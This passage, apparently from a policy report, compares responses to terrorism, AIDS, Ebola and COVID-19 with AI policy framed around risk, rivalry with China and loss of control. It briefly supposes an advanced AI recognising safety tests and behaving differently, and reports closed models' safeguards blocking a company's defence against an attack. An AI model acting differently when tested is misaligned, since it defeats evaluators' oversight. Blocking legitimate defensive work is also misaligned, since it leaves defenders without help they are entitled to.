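Anxious people watched slightly more television news but knew less about Afghanistan, Islam and Osama bin Laden. Their estimated chance of answering at least three of four questions correctly was 17 percentage points lower. This fits poorly with the theory that anxiety makes people better citizens, since anxious people seem to have looked for information without learning much from it. But knowing little about the attackers may have made people more anxious.

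Huddy and colleagues had suggested that anxiety might increase support for protective measures at home, but they found no clear effect on the policies in the table. *Anxiety in Democratic Life* concludes that anxiety raises support for protective policies, including some that could harm democracy. The findings may differ because the researchers asked about different protections.

### How many attacks the spending would have to prevent

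By 2009 American governments were spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, calculated how much terrorism this money would have to stop to be worth spending. They used a standard formula:

Benefit = probability of a successful attack × losses from the attack × reduction in risk

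They assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public removed 50% of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45%. This is generous, because it leaves only 5%. The spending breaks even when its benefit equals its cost, so

attacks per year = $75 billion ÷ (losses per attack × 0.45)

For a bomb that does $100 million of damage, a high estimate for a small attack, the answer is 1,667 attacks a year. Mueller and Stewart write that the new spending would have to prevent or protect against all of them, but this overstates their own result. If the spending removes 45% of the risk, it stops about 750 attacks, which at $100 million each would cost $75 billion, the same as the spending. The last column of the table makes this correction.

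| Type of attack | Losses | Attacks needed to break even | Attacks the new spending must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small bombing | $100 million | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| London transport bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 33 a year | 15 a year |
| September 11 | $200 billion | About 1 a year | About 1 every 3 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal | $5 trillion | 1 every 30 years | 1 every 67 years |

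The Cato Institute (2022), a libertarian think tank, gives figures that match the corrected column: 15 attacks a year like the London one, or one like September 11 about every three years. The correction more than halves the number of attacks but does little to justify the spending, which would still have to stop 750 bombings a year, or about two a day.

The $75 billion also excludes, among other things, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and the time passengers lose at airports. Some travelers drive to avoid those delays, and by one estimate this causes at least 500 extra road deaths a year. For comparison, Mueller and Stewart cite a group of experts who say that $2 billion spent on immunization and nutrition could save more than 1.5 million lives.

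The Department of Homeland Security often had no way to make such comparisons. It frequently gave possible targets up to 80 points for vulnerability and importance and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added the two scores. A building with 75 points for vulnerability and importance and none for likelihood would score 75, while one with 50 and 20 would score 70. The department would therefore protect the first building over the second, even though the first had no likelihood points. Multiplying the scores would have given the first building zero. Adding them made probability neglect, which the experiments on electric shocks found in individuals, part of an official procedure.

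In 2010, after nearly two years of study, a National Research Council committee concluded that "only low confidence" should be placed in most of the Department of Homeland Security's risk analyses.

### Deterrence and very large attacks

Security measures may also deter terrorists from trying, and nobody can count attacks that never began. Effective measures would keep the number of attacks low, so a low number would not prove that the danger was small all along.

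Mueller and Stewart reply that the amount of deterrence required is implausible. By established conventions, an annual risk becomes unacceptable at about one death per 100,000 people. To keep the risk from terrorism below that level, the measures would have to be preventing more than 3,000 American deaths every year. They argue that even if every plot exposed since 2001 had succeeded, the toll would have been much lower. This is a good argument, though exposed plots may be a poor guide to what the most capable terrorists would have tried if airports had been unguarded.

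Very large attacks are harder to assess. If the chance of a nuclear explosion at Grand Central without the new spending were 1% a year, the benefit would be $22.5 billion (0.01 × $5 trillion × 0.45), less than a third of the cost. At 4% it would be $90 billion, more than the cost. No terrorist has ever set off a nuclear weapon, so no one can tell from past attacks whether 1% or 4% is closer, and one could defend almost any security budget by choosing a suitable probability.

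Mueller and Stewart answer that people who fear nuclear terrorism should spend money on preventing it specifically. This is the strongest part of their case because it holds however likely a nuclear attack is. Passenger screening, for example, does little to stop a nuclear bomb. But better intelligence might help prevent both nuclear and other attacks, so spending on the two can't always be separated.

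Their appeal to the insurance market is less convincing. In 2009 the median annual premium for terrorism insurance on a $303 million property was $9,541, which implies that insurers put the yearly chance of an attack on it below one in 30,000. But the federal government had promised to cover part of insurers' losses from terrorism, so they could charge less than the full risk would justify.

Mueller and Stewart acknowledge that some individual measures may be worth their cost even if the measures as a whole are not. The Cato Institute names hardened cockpit doors as a likely example. The September 11 attackers took over planes by entering the cockpits, so a stronger door protects against a specific hazard with little burden on anyone else.

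### Why the alarm lasted

Soon after the September 11 attacks, intelligence agencies estimated that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were in the United States. By 2005 the FBI and other agencies had not found one true al-Qaeda cell there, which should have calmed officials. The FBI's director said that year that he remained "very concerned about what we are not seeing". Undetected cells can exist, but if officials treat both finding cells and finding none as reasons for concern, their beliefs no longer respond to evidence.

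The journalist James Fallows, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, explains how political incentives keep security spending high. A politician who wanted more security can say that it worked if no attack happens, or that the country needs still more if one does. A politician who proposed cuts gets all the blame if there is an attack and no credit if there isn't.

Leaders have nevertheless resisted this pressure and stayed in office. After a suicide bombing killed 241 American service members in Lebanon in 1983, President Reagan eventually withdrew the troops, and he won reelection in 1984. Britain seems to face more terrorism at home than the United States, but it spends proportionately less than half as much on domestic security, and its politicians don't seem to suffer politically for it. The September 11 attacks killed far more people than these earlier attacks, so a restrained response in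 2001 would have been harder. Still, governments had more choice about how to respond to public alarm than they often admitted.

### AIDS before and after Resolution 1308

Fear of AIDS first spread in rich countries in the early 1980s, when doctors didn't know what was killing young gay men. Some people called the disease "the gay plague". *The history of AIDS exceptionalism* (Smith and Whiteside, 2010) recounts how gay activists, health officials and left-wing parties won policies that protected patients' privacy and avoided compulsion, when governments could easily have responded with quarantines and forced testing. Their argument was practical as well as moral, because people who fear punishment avoid testing. New infections in the United States fell from about 130,000 in 1984 to about 60,000 in 1991, though policy was probably not the only reason.

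Alarm does not always lead governments to override people's rights. In this case, the people most at risk were well organized and could explain what a harsh policy would do to them.

Interest in HIV then faded in the West, while the epidemic grew in Africa. In 1990 and 1991, only 6% of the world's spending on HIV prevention went to developing countries.

HIV became a security matter in 2000. American Vice President Al Gore warned that HIV "strikes at the military, and subverts the forces of order and peacekeeping". In July the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1308, which stated that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". The resolution was narrower than its reputation suggests. *Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines* describes it as addressing the effect of HIV on peacekeeping operations in Africa. USA Today reported that the American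 ambassador, Richard Holbrooke, overcame opposition from Russia and China to get the Council to discuss the subject.

The money came soon afterwards. In 2001 Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, asked for a "war chest" of $7 billion to $10 billion. Governments set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria the next year, and President Bush pledged $15 billion to an American AIDS program in 2003.

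Smith and Whiteside find little evidence that AIDS endangered international security. Some of the claims were far-fetched and unkind, such as the suggestion that children orphaned by AIDS would be likely recruits for terrorist and rebel groups. AIDS was still a catastrophe, and the weak security argument drew attention to it.

Whether that argument produced the money is uncertain, because much else was changing. Antiretroviral drugs cost more than $25,000 per patient per year in the 1990s, about $10,000 by 2000 and less than $100 by 2010. Medical charities showed that treatment worked in poor countries, activists demanded it as a human right, and foreign aid was growing overall. According to *HIV/AIDS, SARS, and COVID-19*, international money had started to reach China by the late 1990s, before the resolution. Rushton's *Framing AIDS* compares presenting the disease as a security problem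 with presenting it as a problem of development or of rights.

### Elbe's dilemma

In a 2006 article, the political scientist Stefan Elbe asked whether anyone should present AIDS as a security threat. In favor, he thought it could bring attention and money to a disease that was killing millions. But he gave several reasons against it:

- It shifts responsibility from civil society to armies and intelligence agencies, which can override the civil liberties of people with HIV.
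- It makes help depend on the national interest of the countries that give it.
- It lets governments treat soldiers and elites first, because they keep the state secure.
- It presents an illness as an overwhelming threat when campaigners are trying to reduce the stigma around it.

Elbe concluded that securitization theory can't resolve the dilemma, but that people who are aware of the dangers can reduce them.

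Some of his worries are better supported than others. A 2025 critique, *Health security*, argues that the security frame has produced policies designed to protect people in rich countries, though it accepts that recipient countries benefited from the money. It asks why nobody could simply call an urgent health problem a public health problem. One answer is that people had done so for years while African countries received very little.

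The programs that Smith and Whiteside describe mostly paid for treatment, and by 2006 governments in 111 countries had committed to universal access to prevention and care, so military control did not define the later response.

From about 2007, critics objected instead to the amount of money spent on HIV. Roger England wrote in the *British Medical Journal* that HIV caused 3.7% of deaths but received 25% of international health aid. These figures don't show that the money was badly spent, since aid should go where it does the most good, which may not be where the most people die. In 2004, a panel of eight economists had ranked controlling HIV/AIDS first among health and nutrition projects. England's stronger point was that separate AIDS programs took staff away from public health services, though other researchers found that the programs improved access to care in many neglected areas.

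Selgelid and Enemark note in *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics* that treating a disease as a security matter may suspend ordinary rights, so one could prevent abuse of emergency powers by reserving such treatment for diseases that spread rapidly. HIV spreads slowly and would not qualify. Such a rule could have kept AIDS campaigners from arguing that the disease was a security threat, an argument that may have helped them raise money.

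### Ebola and COVID-19

In September 2014 the Security Council went further than it had on AIDS, declaring in Resolution 2177 that the scale of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was already a threat to international peace and security. *Dimensions of Health Security* lists this resolution and Resolution 1308, on AIDS, as cases in which the Council recognized a disease as a security concern.

President Obama had announced two days earlier that he would send about 3,000 troops to the region, so the resolution can't have caused that decision. The New York Times reported in 2015 that the 11 treatment units American troops built in Liberia had treated only 28 Ebola patients, because most opened after the epidemic had begun to recede.

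Nobody knew in September 2014 that the Ebola outbreak would shrink, so this response wasn't clearly an overreaction. The American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that month that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have up to 1.4 million cases by January if nothing changed. People then altered their burial customs and health workers traced contacts, and the whole epidemic had fewer than 29,000 recorded cases. A warning that prompts effective action will look exaggerated afterwards, just as a mistaken one will.

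The case for using force was weaker. In August 2014 Liberia's government sent soldiers to seal off West Point, a crowded district of the capital. Residents clashed with them, a teenager died, and the government lifted the quarantine after about ten days.

When COVID-19 spread in 2020, several leaders compared it to a war. President Macron told the French that they were at war, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson said that Britain must act like any wartime government. This language may help people accept sacrifices, but it gives them little idea of when the sacrifices should end, because a pandemic doesn't end with a surrender as a war can.

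Emergency laws varied a great deal in how they limited government power. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no fixed end date. It withdrew that power in June, but also made it easier for the government to declare health emergencies later. Britain's Coronavirus Act, passed the same month, required a House of Commons vote every six months and expired after two years. However, British ministers imposed most lockdown rules under an older law, with little scrutiny beforehand. Still, the two governments faced the same virus and chose very different limits on their own power, so the danger alone doesn't explain the difference.

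### Panic, neglect and the Pandemic Agreement

Smith and Whiteside describe a response to AIDS that swung between inaction and "fevered aid". Public health experts call this the cycle of panic and neglect. Governments pay for laboratories and stockpiles during an outbreak, then lose interest when it ends, even though preparing for the next one is cheapest then.

After COVID-19, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) tried to break the cycle with a treaty. The WHO describes the Pandemic Agreement, which its assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, as legally binding. But Lambert (2026) reports for NPR, in *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'*, that the agreement is not yet in effect. Despite the headline, governments have adopted the text but not signed it, because they first have to finish an annex.

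The annex would set rules for sharing dangerous pathogens, their genetic data, and the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Negotiators have failed to agree on it since July 2025 (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Algeria, speaking for African countries, insists that access to pathogens and a share of the benefits are inseparable. Indonesia said that no country wants its response to the next pandemic "to depend on charity".

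A country that reports a new virus quickly helps everyone else, but it may immediately face travel bans and still be the last to get the vaccine. Fear doesn't resolve this conflict between national and shared interests and could make it worse, since frightened governments want to secure doses for their own citizens first.

In September 2026 negotiators were still discussing what counts as a pathogen "with pandemic potential". Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. That month Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported the opposite view from someone who had helped shape the original agreement. Governments now aim to have the PABS annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment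 to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026), more than seven years after COVID-19 appeared.

Neglect only partly explains the delay, because negotiators still meet regularly. Congress could pass the Patriot Act in 45 days because only one country's legislature had to agree and few of its members objected. A treaty needs the consent of the countries that expect to carry its burdens, which makes it slower but lets them object before the rules apply.

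### What differed between the cases

The table applies the four policy tests to the main examples.

| Policy | Clear hazard | Burdens fit the hazard | People can check and revise it | Outlasts the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk phone records | Yes, terrorist attacks | No, it covered nearly everyone's calls for minimal value | Not until the 2013 leak | Until 2015 |
| Extra domestic security spending | Often vague | Poorly overall, though some measures did better | Officials did little evaluation | Yes |
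| AIDS funding after 2000 | Yes for the disease, weak for security | Disputed | Yes, through open debate | Yes, despite a backlash |
| American troops against Ebola | Yes | Reasonable when ordered, excessive in hindsight | Yes, by counting patients | No need, since the mission was temporary |
| Pandemic Agreement | Negotiators are still defining it | Disputed | Not yet | Not yet in effect |

The disease policies generally did better on the third test, probably partly because they had no human enemy. Terrorists can read a published list of weak points and change their plans, which gives officials a real reason for secrecy but also a convenient excuse for it. Health officials can publish their data and mistakes without helping a virus, so outsiders can find out which measures work.

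The lack of an enemy may also explain why interest in disease kept fading while spending on counterterrorism lasted. After a quiet year, people may imagine that terrorists are still plotting, but they find it hard to imagine a virus that doesn't exist yet. People can still find an enemy in a disease, however, by blaming those who have it. In the West many blamed gay men for AIDS, and in China many at first saw it as a Western disease.

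Counterterrorism and pandemic policies both responded to deaths that had already happened, then had to deal with forecasts of more. HIV policy was easier to correct because doctors could count new infections, while officials trying to prevent a second September 11 had no comparable series of events to learn from.

### Which case AI resembles

The answer depends on how the threat is framed. A rival state can adapt and hide its work, as terrorists can, so officials who fear a rival will want secrecy. They may also never find evidence that reassures them, because a rival that seems to be behind might have a secret program. The history of the Patriot Act suggests that putting an expiry date on a measure would help only if someone outside the agencies could find out what the measure had achieved.

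The *Statement on AI Risk* puts AI in the same sentence as pandemics, and the risk described by the loss-of-control frame has much in common with them. An accident in one country could harm every other, and all governments would benefit from early warning. They might also face the conflict that has delayed the Pandemic Agreement, if some countries had to report dangers while others kept most of the benefits of AI. The comparison is limited because an advanced AI system might recognize a safety test and behave differently during it. Evaluators could then have a good reason to keep some tests secret, which epidemiologists seldom have.

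Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that managing AI as a risk could make insecurity seem permanent. Security spending after 2001 also gives this warning some support, since the spending continued long after officials had failed to find the enemy they expected.

The present-harm frame most resembles the early response to AIDS, in which the people affected were alive, identifiable and able to argue about the remedy. Parents and workers affected by AI can also argue from experience, which nobody can do about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

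Mueller and Stewart's formula can still help with such a catastrophe if it is used to find how likely the disaster must be for a law to break even. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety law costs $10 billion a year and would cut the risk of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. The law breaks even if the yearly chance of the disaster is 1%, because $10 billion ÷ ($10 trillion × 0.1) = 0.01. On these numbers, someone who puts the chance at 0.1% should oppose the law, and someone who puts it at 3% should support it. The calculation can't show who is right, but it shows that they need to argue about whether the chance is above 1%. The method doesn't work for extinction, because most people wouldn't put a dollar value on it.

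Terrorism and pandemics are a poor basis for a general rule about alarm. They are famous because governments reacted strongly, so they can't show how often governments ignore warnings. In both cases, alarm rose along with a real danger, and the deaths alone would probably have led to some of the policies. It is more informative to compare responses within each case, such as Reagan's with Bush's, or Hungary's emergency law with Britain's. These comparisons show that alarmed governments can write rules with limits and reviews, but often don't. To estimate how often alarm leads to bad policy, researchers would need a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, including warnings that proved false and warnings that governments ignored.

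## Policy made when a rival state is the threat

When officials see falling behind another country as the greatest danger from AI, they start to see safety rules as a handicap. Companies then have less reason to test their models carefully, and officials in the rival country notice the haste and feel they must hurry too. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early version of this argument in a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They distinguished the dangers of a race, and of one side winning it, from the danger of race language itself. They argued that even if nobody is racing, such language makes careful discussion harder and may start a race.

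The Cold War is a partial example. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president partly on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. By September 1961 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, far fewer than Kennedy's speeches had implied. The arms race continued even after the United States learned that the gap was imaginary. The country went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, though it also had other reasons to build them.

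### How a belief about the rival changes the best choice

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to make companies test powerful models before release or let them rush. The table uses invented numbers to show how good each outcome is for A. The same numbers apply to B with the roles reversed.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 4 | 0 |
| A rushes | 3 | 1 |

Both countries do best if both test. But A has to choose without knowing what B will do. If A thinks B will test with probability p, its expected results are:

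- Testing: 4p
- Rushing: 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Testing is the better choice for A if p is above one half. At 70%, testing is worth 2.8 and rushing 2.4. At 40%, testing is worth 1.6 and rushing 1.8. A speech that lowers A's confidence in B from 70% to 40% reverses A's best choice, even if B has done nothing new. Once B sees A rushing, it should rush too, because it would get 1 by rushing and 0 by testing. Each country then gets 1 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had tested, and each can cite the other's haste as proof that it was right to worry.

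Race language can also make falling behind seem worse. If A's officials come to see falling behind as a catastrophe and lower its payoff from 0 to −5, A should test only if it is more than 86% sure that B will too.

The argument depends on these numbers. If rushing while B tests were worth 5 instead of 3, A should rush whatever it believed about B, and calmer language would make no difference. Only something that changed the payoffs, such as an agreement that both sides could verify and enforce, would help. If two rushing countries would probably both suffer serious accidents, so that the 1 became −1, A should test whatever B did. People who blame race language assume that caution is in each country's interest as long as the other is cautious too. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the real payoffs.

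### National security in company lobbying

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy that follows from race language, in which a country gives up safety oversight to win. This policy makes sense only if a technological lead lasts, rules slow companies down a lot, and the extra speed adds more to national security than the oversight would. Abiri disputes all three conditions, noting, for example, that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Supporters of racing can reply that even a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI greatly speeds up its own development.

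Abiri documents how companies used national security arguments in March 2025, when the US government asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Amazon argued that open markets served the country's security interests.

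Anthropic's submission fits the pattern less well. The company asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment and warned that energy shortages could push developers overseas. But it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly, so it used national security to argue for more oversight as well as less regulation.

The argument predates chatbots. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. A company can use this argument against almost any rule it dislikes, which is a reason to check it carefully, though it can still be true when it serves the company's interests.

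In September 2026, Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, told the UN Security Council that his company had slowed its AI development before and would do so again. Roytburg (2026) observes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that this undercuts the industry's usual claim that it can't escape the race.

It is harder to show that the lobbying changed policy. President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI two months before the companies sent in their ideas. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the race to China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That vote went against what Abiri calls the "nearly irresistible" national security case against regulation. Trump's order against state AI laws that December gave OpenAI and Google some of what they had asked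 for, but many Republicans wanted the same thing.

Abiri sees a similar pattern in China. In 2023 the government dropped a plan to license all generative AI services before release, while keeping security assessments and strict rules on content. President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips. But he also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges", so he was not arguing only for speed. Abiri admits that the Chinese evidence is circumstantial because the government deliberates in secret. A desire for economic growth could explain the looser rules just as well.

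### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A government can keep its safety rules and still tolerate more danger under them. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race with China has let AI developers set weaker risk thresholds, the levels of danger above which someone has to act.

They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped build the first atomic bombs and later developed risk analysis methods during the arms race with the Soviet Union. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks of daily life. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and leave others to decide which to accept.

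Starr's limit was not especially strict. If everyone in the United States faced that much risk today, it would kill about 34,000 people a year. Its advantage was that anyone could read it and object. Khlaaf and West object mainly that the people who build AI systems also decide how safe those systems need to be. This would be a problem even without a Chinese competitor.

The nuclear example also suggests that rivalry need not weaken safety, since Americans developed these methods during an arms race. They were less careful with the weapons program itself. American and Soviet open-air tests spread radioactive fallout until the two countries agreed to stop them in 1963.

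OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the other developer. The clause covers American competitors as well as Chinese ones, so it shows that competition can lower safety requirements, but not that talk of China has done so.

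### The renamed safety institutes

The British and American governments both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI testing bodies in 2025. Critics saw this as a sign that security and competition were replacing safety, but the two cases differ.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and set up a team with the Home Office to study how criminals use AI. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. This was largely true, because it had concentrated on severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons from the start. In July it announced a £15 million research fund for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Most of the work it dropped belonged to the present-harm frame.

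The American change had more to do with rivalry. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, almost the reverse of Abiri's complaint. The center kept its voluntary testing agreements with companies and its work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Its new tasks were to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models and to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. That September it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek much easier to hijack than American ones.

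Neither institute had the power to block a dangerous model before it was renamed, so the renaming did not take that power away. To learn whether the renaming weakened safety work, researchers would have to compare the number and depth of tests before and after, including tests for dangers unrelated to foreign states.

### What security language has achieved

Fear of a rival has also helped to produce measures that many safety advocates want. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, calls for the government to test the most advanced models for national security risks and to help companies protect their technology from theft. Officials who dislike most regulation can support such measures because they see them as defense.

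Chip controls have had support from both parties since the Biden administration sharply tightened them in October 2022. They could make caution more attractive. In the payoff example, suppose B can't get enough chips to pull far ahead, so A gets 2 instead of 0 when it tests and B rushes. Testing is then A's best choice whatever it thinks B will do. But a lead helps safety only if the leading country uses some of it for testing, and officials afraid of losing the lead may never want to. The controls can also increase the rival's fear. In 2023 China's UN ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and obstructing other countries' development.

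The newest control took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies could not legally buy the best American chips, but they could rent computing power from data centers in other countries that had them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains how it restricts this:

- Exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
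- They also need a license for most shipments of such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the government sees a risk that buyers will pass them on.
- Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so officials may still revise the rule. The rule could slow Chinese AI development, but it doesn't require anyone to test a model for safety.

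The same rule removed an export control on model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run a model. The Biden administration had created this control in January 2025 as part of a wider licensing system. That May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the system. So political support for protecting AI from rivals has limits, at least when the protection also burdens American companies and friendly countries.

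### Chinese open-weight models

On 20 November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The report compared these models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Congress heard a warning about Huawei in 2012 but later had to set up a $5 billion program to remove its equipment and that of another Chinese company, ZTE. This comparison is the mobilizing hypothesis applied to a rival state, with Huawei as a case where the response to an early warning came too late.

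Part of the danger the chairmen describe comes from a specific Chinese model. In September an American developer reported that this model, the newest from Zhipu, could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. It did so about as well as an American model that its developer had thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the renamed American testing center, called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks. According to the chairmen, anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

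This is useful information about safety, and fear of China helped bring it to Congress's attention. But the same fear seems to have shaped the remedy. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on using them in federal contract work. An American model would reduce dependence on China and the risk of hidden foreign influence, but people could strip its safeguards too. In September, Congress had also advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

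Chinese models can also help defenders. Clement Delangue, who heads the AI company Hugging Face, told the Security Council in September about an attack on his company by OpenAI's models. His team tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model.

The chairmen also report that the Chinese are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. This supports Abiri's point that leads don't last. Abiri thinks a lead this short isn't worth the loss of oversight, but the chairmen take this as a reason for the United States to compete harder.

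### Talking to the rival

The United States and China reached several small agreements on AI in late 2026, which shows that race language does not make cooperation impossible. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. That same week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

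The two governments announced a formal dialogue and an incident channel a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The dialogue is meant for discussing risks and benefits, and the governments scheduled another meeting for November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

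After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he argued that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), so for now the reports are mainly evidence of what Bessent said.

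In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) expects countries to cooperate on commercial AI and technical standards while military AI remains secretive and competitive. Max draws an analogy from a study of the European Union and Russia, which kept trading in energy even as their security relations collapsed. The events of autumn 2026 fit this prediction only partly, because the two leaders reportedly agreed about military AI while their governments fought over commercial chips and models.

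The agreements also require little sacrifice. A channel for reporting incidents may prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, as the telephone and telegraph links of the Cold War were meant to, but it doesn't slow either country down, so it is compatible with Nathan Sears's argument about why great powers refuse burdensome joint limits. A better test of that argument would be an agreement that made both countries delay a powerful model until they had tested it.

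### Stated reasons and other causes

Officials with very different policies have used the same language about a race with China. In his farewell address in January 2025, President Biden said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI, and he also called for safeguards. Trump, who also wants to beat China, dismissed Biden's safeguards as a threat to American leadership. The two presidents shared a fear but reached opposite conclusions about safety rules, so the fear alone can't explain either policy. Their beliefs about the drawbacks of regulation and their choice of advisers probably mattered a great deal.

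The chip rule shows how several causes can combine in one decision. Its official purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using foreign data centers to get around existing restrictions. The document adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although the bureau belongs to the Commerce Department.

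The rule's timing suggests other motives. Investigators suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. A week before the rule appeared, Bessent had criticized the Commerce Department for acting too late. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Lawmakers had also been asking for such a measure since 2025, and the House had passed a bill on it. Rivalry with China explains well why the rule exists, but the scandal may better explain why it appeared in November 2026.

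Trade and diplomacy can evidently weaken a security measure even when a government says it is in a race for supremacy. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick may have delayed the restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing. Trump's administration also lets China buy Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, under license.

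## Policy made when AI itself is the threat

The loss-of-control frame reached heads of government within months of the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence to the European Parliament. That November, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

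The declaration required nothing of the governments that signed it. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk at which they would hold a model back. By the third, in Paris in February 2025, about 15 months after the first, alarm no longer dominated. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, the United States and Britain declined to sign its closing statement, and Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety".

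The AI Safety Institute that Britain announced at Bletchley lasted longer. In November 2026, under its new name, it briefed the prime minister on AI that helps build its own successors. The warnings of 2023 therefore helped create a group of specialists who could assess later warnings. However, an agency whose job is to look for danger will usually report some.

### Rules for the most powerful models

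Lawmakers who fear future models have to say which ones a rule covers before anyone knows what those models can do. The best-known laws and bills use the amount of computation that goes into training, which engineers estimate with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model), on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). The training took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ that President Biden and California's legislature chose.

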